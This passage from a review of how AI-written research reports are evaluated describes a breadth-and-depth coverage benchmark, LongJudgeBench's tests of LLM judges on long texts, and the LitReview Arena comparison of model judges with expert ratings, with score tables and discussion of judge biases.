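This produces 144 tasks with about 306 items each. The agent sees only the request. A judge decides whether the report satisfies each item, and a partly covered item counts as unsatisfied.

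A plain count of satisfied items would give the same score to a report that touches on all ten branches and one that explores two of them thoroughly. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate two scores. Breadth gives each branch equal weight. Depth gives more weight to the best-covered branches and rewards reports that follow a chain of links without gaps. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean:

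overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report with 20 percent breadth and 80 percent depth scores 40, while one with 50 percent on both scores 50. The table gives averages for five of the 16 agents tested.

| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8 | 43.1 | 54.0 |
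| Qwen3.8 Max | 36.5 | 31.1 | 44.1 |

Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9 with the researchers' own search tools and 36.5 with a search of the whole web. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model explored the topic in each setting. A simpler explanation may be that their tools search a copy of Wikipedia, where the checklist items come from.

The scores also depend on which model builds the checklist. Claude Opus 4.8 built the original tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest on them. When the researchers rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, all four agents they retested lost between 12 and 18 points. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to tell whether Claude has an unfair advantage in the original version. But a drop of this size means that the 57 percent should be read as the share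 of one model's selection of links that Claude covers, not as the share of a topic's important content.

The ranking of reports is more trustworthy than the percentages. Three experts rated 72 reports from six agents. Within each task, their ratings of overall quality had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the coverage score, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of satisfied items. But the items don't define importance any better than a survey's items do. An editor may link two articles for many reasons, and a good report may not need that connection.

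### How well judges grade very long reports

All of these methods break the work into small decisions, but many evaluators ask a judge to score the whole report. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026; a different Chen from the revision study) built LongJudgeBench to test how well this works, in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. The texts, in six sets, average 9,250 tokens. For texts with scores or rankings, accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people did. The last column gives the best result, in percent, from any combination of judge and prompt.

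| Texts | Median tokens | What people judged | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese | 9,605 | Comprehensiveness, insight, readability and whether the report follows the instructions | 74.7 |
| Research reports in Chinese and English | 9,610 | Structure, presentation and bias | 57.1 |
| Scientific surveys | 35,949 | Structure; content | 82.1; 78.5 |
| Creative writing | 2,179 | Which of two texts is better | 63.9 |
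| Long chains of reasoning | 1,693 | Whether the final answer matches a known one | 89.2 |
| Systematic reviews | 4,516 | Which of two reviews has more insight | 60.0 |

The annotators' qualifications vary. Three experts in relevant fields scored each of the Chinese reports, pairs of doctoral researchers ranked the surveys, and eight graduate students in medicine or biology compared the reviews.

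Few of these labels required anyone to check a report against its sources. Chen and colleagues state that annotators of the bilingual reports assessed the document rather than exhaustively verifying its facts. LongJudgeBench therefore mostly tests whether a judge shares readers' opinions of a report. The reasoning texts have labels that are right or wrong, but they aren't syntheses.

Qwen3-Max with a reference text to compare against was the most accurate judge on average, at 67.4 percent. The mean across all 32 combinations of judge and prompt was 56.4 percent. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two texts, which makes the judges look slightly worse than they are. Ties count as wrong unless people also tied the two reports, and refusals and inputs that are too long count as wrong too. On the bilingual reports, GPT-4o-mini was only 35 percent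 accurate, but its scores had a positive rank correlation of 0.35 with the human scores. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target, since the experts who scored the Chinese reports agreed with each other only 68 percent of the time.

Additional material improved accuracy only on some tasks. A known answer raised average accuracy on the reasoning texts from 55 to 82 percent. A list of criteria raised it from 55 to 71 percent on the Chinese reports, but the same kind of list lowered it on the systematic reviews. Longer texts were consistently harder to judge in only three of the six sets.

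One failure shows how length can mislead a judge. A user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on the general use of simulation software, and dealt with the uncertain direction in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, apparently out of 10, and people gave it 5.87. A checklist that included the user's actual problem might have caught this.

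Some verdicts depended on the order in which the judges saw the texts. When the researchers swapped two systematic reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier preference in 56 percent of cases, and even the most consistent judge did so in 21 percent. None of the judges was a current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so newer models may do better.

### Comparing judges with experts' own reading

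A common way to validate a judge is to show people its scores and ask whether they agree. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people with research experience read ten reports, reviewed a judge's scores and reasons on 254 criteria, and called 97.5 percent reasonable. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because people who have just read a plausible reason for a score may accept it without forming their own opinion. In *STORYSUMM*, workers similarly accepted a false objection from GPT-4.

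In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected experts' opinions without showing them a judge's scores. They recruited 105 researchers who had written papers on artificial intelligence and matched them to topics they knew. Each researcher read two anonymous literature reviews side by side and chose the better one on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. This produced about 3,000 comparisons of reviews written by nine systems and by people.

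Model judges ranked the reviews quite differently from the experts, with a rank correlation of about 0.47, though this figure is imprecise if it compares ten ranks. Zhao and colleagues found the disagreement especially large on structure and research suggestions.

The systems also did worst on those qualities. They won only 23 percent of the decisive comparisons with human-written reviews. GPT-5.2, the best of them, was rated almost as highly as people for supporting its claims, at 1,537 points against 1,566. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, it would win 46 percent of comparisons with people on that quality, 26 percent on structure and 19 percent on research suggestions. An evaluation based only on citations would have missed most of the difference between GPT-5.2 and the human authors.

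Zhao and colleagues then gave a judge examples of the experts' decisions on similar topics, along with research gaps that people had identified. The judge's rank correlation with the experts rose to between 0.78 and 0.79, about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. This judge depends on thousands of expert decisions, all about artificial intelligence, so using it for medicine or law would probably require new expert comparisons.
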